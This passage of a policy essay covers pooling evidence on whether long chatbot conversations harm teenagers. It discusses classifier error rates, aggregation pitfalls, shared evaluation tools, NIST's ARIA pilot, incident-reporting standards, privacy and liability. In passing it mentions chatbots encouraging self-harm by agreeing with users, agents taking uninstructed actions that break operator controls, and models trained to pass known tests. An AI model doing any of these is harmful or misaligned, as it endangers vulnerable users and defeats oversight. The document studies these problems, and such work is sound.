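
| Shared item | Possible agreement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | A reply that encourages self-harm and, counted separately, emergency care for self-harm | One study counts replies and another counts injuries |
| Classifier | Every provider's classifier labels the same test conversations | Different error rates look like different risks |
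| Exposure counts | Numbers of teenagers, conversations and messages, by length of conversation | Nobody can calculate a rate |
| Age groups | 13–15 and 16–17, with a note of how the provider determined age | One provider's "teenagers" include many adults |
| Model versions | The exact model, the date and whether teen protections were on | An average mixes a safer model with a worse one |
| Outcome data | The same questionnaire or hospital codes for every participant | Providers see only the harms that users mention in a chat |
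| Link | One code per consenting participant in every dataset | A teenager who spends an hour on each of three chatbots looks like three lighter users |

The test conversations must include long ones, because longer conversations have more replies that could be wrongly flagged. A classifier that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 will flag 0.1% of harmless conversations with 10 replies and 3% of those with 300, so the long ones would look 30 times as dangerous. Real failures accumulate in the same way. If one chatbot reply in 10,000 is bad no matter how long the conversation has run, a teenager who splits one long conversation into 30 short ones is no safer. Providers would therefore need to report bad replies per message at each stage of a conversation, as well as per conversation.

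Adding up everybody's counts can also give a wrong answer. In this invented example, long conversations make no difference in either product:

| | Harmed, with long conversations | Harmed, without |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| Homework assistant | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 198 of 99,000 (0.2%) |
| Both together | 202 of 11,000 (1.8%) | 398 of 109,000 (0.4%) |

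In the last row, long conversations look five times as dangerous, because the companion app has both more long conversations and more troubled users. The remedy is to compare teenagers within each product first and then average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

*combined difference = sum of (difference / SE²) / sum of (1 / SE²)*

SE is the standard error of each difference. Suppose three providers find 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15 more emergency visits per 100 teenagers with long conversations, with standard errors of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Each result alone could easily be chance. Combined, they give an estimate of 0.14 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.28), which the providers can calculate without exchanging transcripts. The formula assumes that few teenagers are in more than one sample, which is another reason to have a shared code.

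Even with this result, showing that long conversations caused the visits would take a trial, such as one that sets a time limit for randomly chosen heavy users.

### Shared simulations and reporting formats

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has proposed a public system for comparing how models behave. Evaluators would contribute simulated situations that anyone can replay with any model, and written rules that an AI judge uses to label the results. The transcripts would be open, so others could challenge the labels or look for behaviour that the first evaluators missed.

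For the question about teenagers, specialists in adolescent mental health could design a simulated 15-year-old who keeps talking for 200 messages. Testing every provider's model with this simulated user would show whether bad replies become more common late in a conversation, and in which models, but not how many teenagers have such conversations or what happens to them. Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that can make a model look better or worse than it is.

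Some of the tools for this already exist, but the public system that would connect them is still a proposal. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and DeepMind, have used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, turns a description of a behaviour into test scenarios, simulates the user in each and exports the transcripts in a format that works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software.

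A shared reporting format is further along. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a working tool that gathers published test results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It matches the different names that people use for the same model and traces each score to a particular test, subset and scoring rule. It also flags missing information, and there is a great deal of it:

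- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting that a reader would need to repeat the test.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last figure is the most worrying for anyone who wants to combine results. Some of the differences probably come from settings that nobody recorded, and the format can reveal such disagreements but not resolve them. Because the format describes tests, it would also need extra fields for the teenage question, such as conversation length and the user's apparent age. In a related effort at an earlier stage, the American standards agency took comments on draft templates for describing datasets and models until September 16, 2026, according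 to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

### Shared tests with people

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI evaluation measures *first-order* effects, such as whether a reply is toxic, and neglects *second-order* effects, the longer-term consequences of using the system. It calls for a new community of computer scientists, social scientists and measurement specialists to study second-order effects. It proposes using *red teaming*, where people try to make a system fail, to identify what can go wrong, and field tests with ordinary users to measure how often it does. This position paper recommends these methods but doesn't test them.

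Schwartz has since helped to design an organisation along these lines, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters describe its two main components in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026). In the *testing sandbox*, large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what they did with the answers, including when they ignored them or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same scenarios, so that researchers could see where automated tests give different results from human use. The *metrics hub* would turn the records into regular indicators, including a group for early signs of harm such as binge-like use.

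FRAME could show whether panel members rely on a chatbot more after several weeks, which a benchmark can't. But Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that nobody can ethically study severe emotional dependence directly, so the sandbox would use milder proxy scenarios. The value of the results would depend on checking that the proxies predict the real harm. The paper reports no trials and leaves the exact formulas and data formats for later.

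NIST has actually run a test of this kind. In its overview of the programme, called ARIA, NIST wrote that field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each application faced fixed prompts, red teamers and ordinary users. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three of them, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

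| Kind of test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The applications can't be compared with one another because each had a different task. Within each column, though, the score depends heavily on the kind of test. The TV guide scored worst with ordinary users, and the meal planner scored worst on fixed prompts. I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers, since each task had only three to eight fixed prompts.

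The pilot also shows why contributors need to check their labels against each other. In the uncalibrated annotations, 29% of the clear answers (185 of 630) were that an application had broken its rules, compared with 18% (49 of 267) in the calibrated ones. Two research groups that reported these figures separately might think they had found a real difference.

ARIA's tasks were harmless stand-ins. For example, keeping a television plot secret represented withholding private or dangerous information. It is an open question whether success at one predicts success at the other. NIST has continued the work, and its publications list includes a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated September 18, 2026. A broader NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until October 6.

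### Official standards for incident reports

Many organisations already collect reports relevant to AI harms. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by the head of the nonprofit behind the AI Incident Database, counts about 23 in incident reporting alone, plus others that track security threats, child safety and faulty consumer products. If they all recorded the same fields, an analyst could at least find duplicates and compare similar cases.

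The OECD has drafted a common form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own portal for product recalls. They kept the criteria that appeared in at least three systems and added a few they considered essential. The resulting form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They planned to test it by letting people submit reports to the OECD's monitor, which had until then relied on news reports. CSET has also drafted a template, intended for compulsory, voluntary and citizens' reports.

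At the OECD's request, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is turning the 29 criteria into a formal standard. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 19, 2027. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still lists the project as under development. The draft doesn't determine who must report, when or to whom.

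The ISO draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses, whereas the OECD would call many of those events hazards. Two countries could both follow the standard while one counted injuries and the other counted mostly near misses, so anyone adding up their reports would have to separate the two first. The form also can't show how many teenagers had long conversations and came to no harm.

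At a NIST workshop on AI incident management on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026): attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second includes a chatbot that encourages self-harm by agreeing with the user, so it covers the question about teenagers. But NIST's planned recommendations for that category will focus particularly on national security and public safety, so individual tragedies might not be covered, even if they keep happening.

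NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced the report of a workshop in which more than 400 people took part. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term American agencies now use.) The report lists information sharing as one area for future work. For now, the most concrete American guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's controls. The practices are voluntary and aimed at events like the Hugging Face attack rather than harm to chatbot users.

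### Privacy and trade secrets

Teenagers' conversations about self-harm are about as private as data gets, and deleting the names isn't enough, because a long conversation can identify someone through a school, an illness or a family quarrel. A *secure analysis room* avoids handing out copies. For the teenage question it could work like this:

1. Teenagers and their parents consent, and the study gives each participant a random code.
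2. Providers submit each participant's number of long conversations, the model versions and the classifier's labels under that code. Hospitals submit the dates of emergency visits.
3. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, joins the records.
4. Researchers analyse them on that body's computers. Staff check every result before it leaves and block any table that describes only a few people.

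Most of the analysis needs only counts and labels, so hardly anybody would have to read a transcript. The weak point is that requiring parental consent would exclude teenagers who hide a chatbot relationship from their parents, and they may be at the greatest risk. A study could compare its participants' usage with anonymous totals for all teenage users to see what kinds of users are missing, but it would still lack the missing teenagers' hospital records.

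FRAME instead recreates an organisation's working conditions in the sandbox, so the organisation never has to share its data. This protects privacy and trade secrets very well, but it means FRAME cannot measure how often a harm occurs among real users.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep usage data secret, but they can report a rate without disclosing the total. A provider could draw a random sample of 100,000 conversations with teenagers and report the results by conversation length without revealing how many conversations it has.

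European law can compel companies to share data with researchers. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to minors and to mental health. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

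This route has been open since October 29, 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the law covers under separate rules. The Act could give researchers much of the data they need for the teenage question, but only from designated services. A companion app with two million users falls outside it, even if its users are at far greater risk. Researchers also can't use the law to get data that a company never recorded.

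### Legal liability

McGregor notes that the records a company needs to make a product safer are also evidence in a product liability case. If a provider finds a link between long conversations and self-harm, opposing lawyers can use that finding against it, so it may prefer not to look. McGregor thinks companies share information about security flaws more readily because the commercial considerations are simpler.

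The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments for learning. Legal protection fits more naturally with information sharing, and American hospitals already have protected sharing of this kind. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps the safety analyses that hospitals send to special organisations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still obtain their medical records.

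A similar law for AI could protect a provider's analysis of long conversations but not the conversations themselves, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by submitting it. A bereaved family could then still sue using the chat logs, although it might never learn that the company had seen the same pattern in a thousand other cases. I think that drawback is hard to justify unless the public gets the overall findings in return. Protection also doesn't make anybody look for harm. McGregor suggests governments as another source that depends less on vendors, because they use a great deal of AI themselves and have their own reasons to record its failures.

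### Known tests and new harms

Once developers know the test conversations, they can train a model to pass them without making it safer. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted organisation keep the test data secret and reuse it. Developers submit a model, and the organisation runs the tests on its own computers and releases only the overall findings. An audit that would otherwise take months and cover one product can then cover every similar product, including later versions.

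The software was released with a working example that compared three models at recognising personal names common in different languages. Failures at this task may have contributed to moderation errors on Facebook. The prototype had one test for language models, so it shows that the method can run but does not establish that it prevents harm.

The secrecy depends on the organisation having a copy of the model. ChatGPT and Claude normally run on their makers' servers, where every secret test conversation would appear in the company's logs. An evaluator could replace the conversations after each use and keep a few old ones to check that the new set is equally difficult, or the company could install the model in a secure room that neither side controls alone. Both options cost more. Outsiders also can't check whether secret questions are any good, while the main strength of Transluce's open transcripts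 is that they allow this check. A sensible compromise would be to publish each set after it is retired.

Fixed categories cause a different problem, because a form limited to self-harm and sexual content won't reveal a harm nobody thought of. Open-text fields help reveal such harms. In a questionnaire for the ARIA pilot, NIST asked red teamers whether harmful results had occurred outside the planned scenario, and if so, in what way. When several answers describe the same new harm, the organisers can define it and add a category.

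When researchers name a new harm, they need to relabel old records, or the harm will seem to have begun when it was named. Suppose researchers suspect in 2028 that chatbots that remember earlier conversations make teenagers more jealous of their friends. They could check whether this was already happening in 2026 only if somebody had kept the transcripts. Privacy is a good reason to delete them. Keeping a small random sample under strict access rules would preserve some of the evidence, but a sample of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000.
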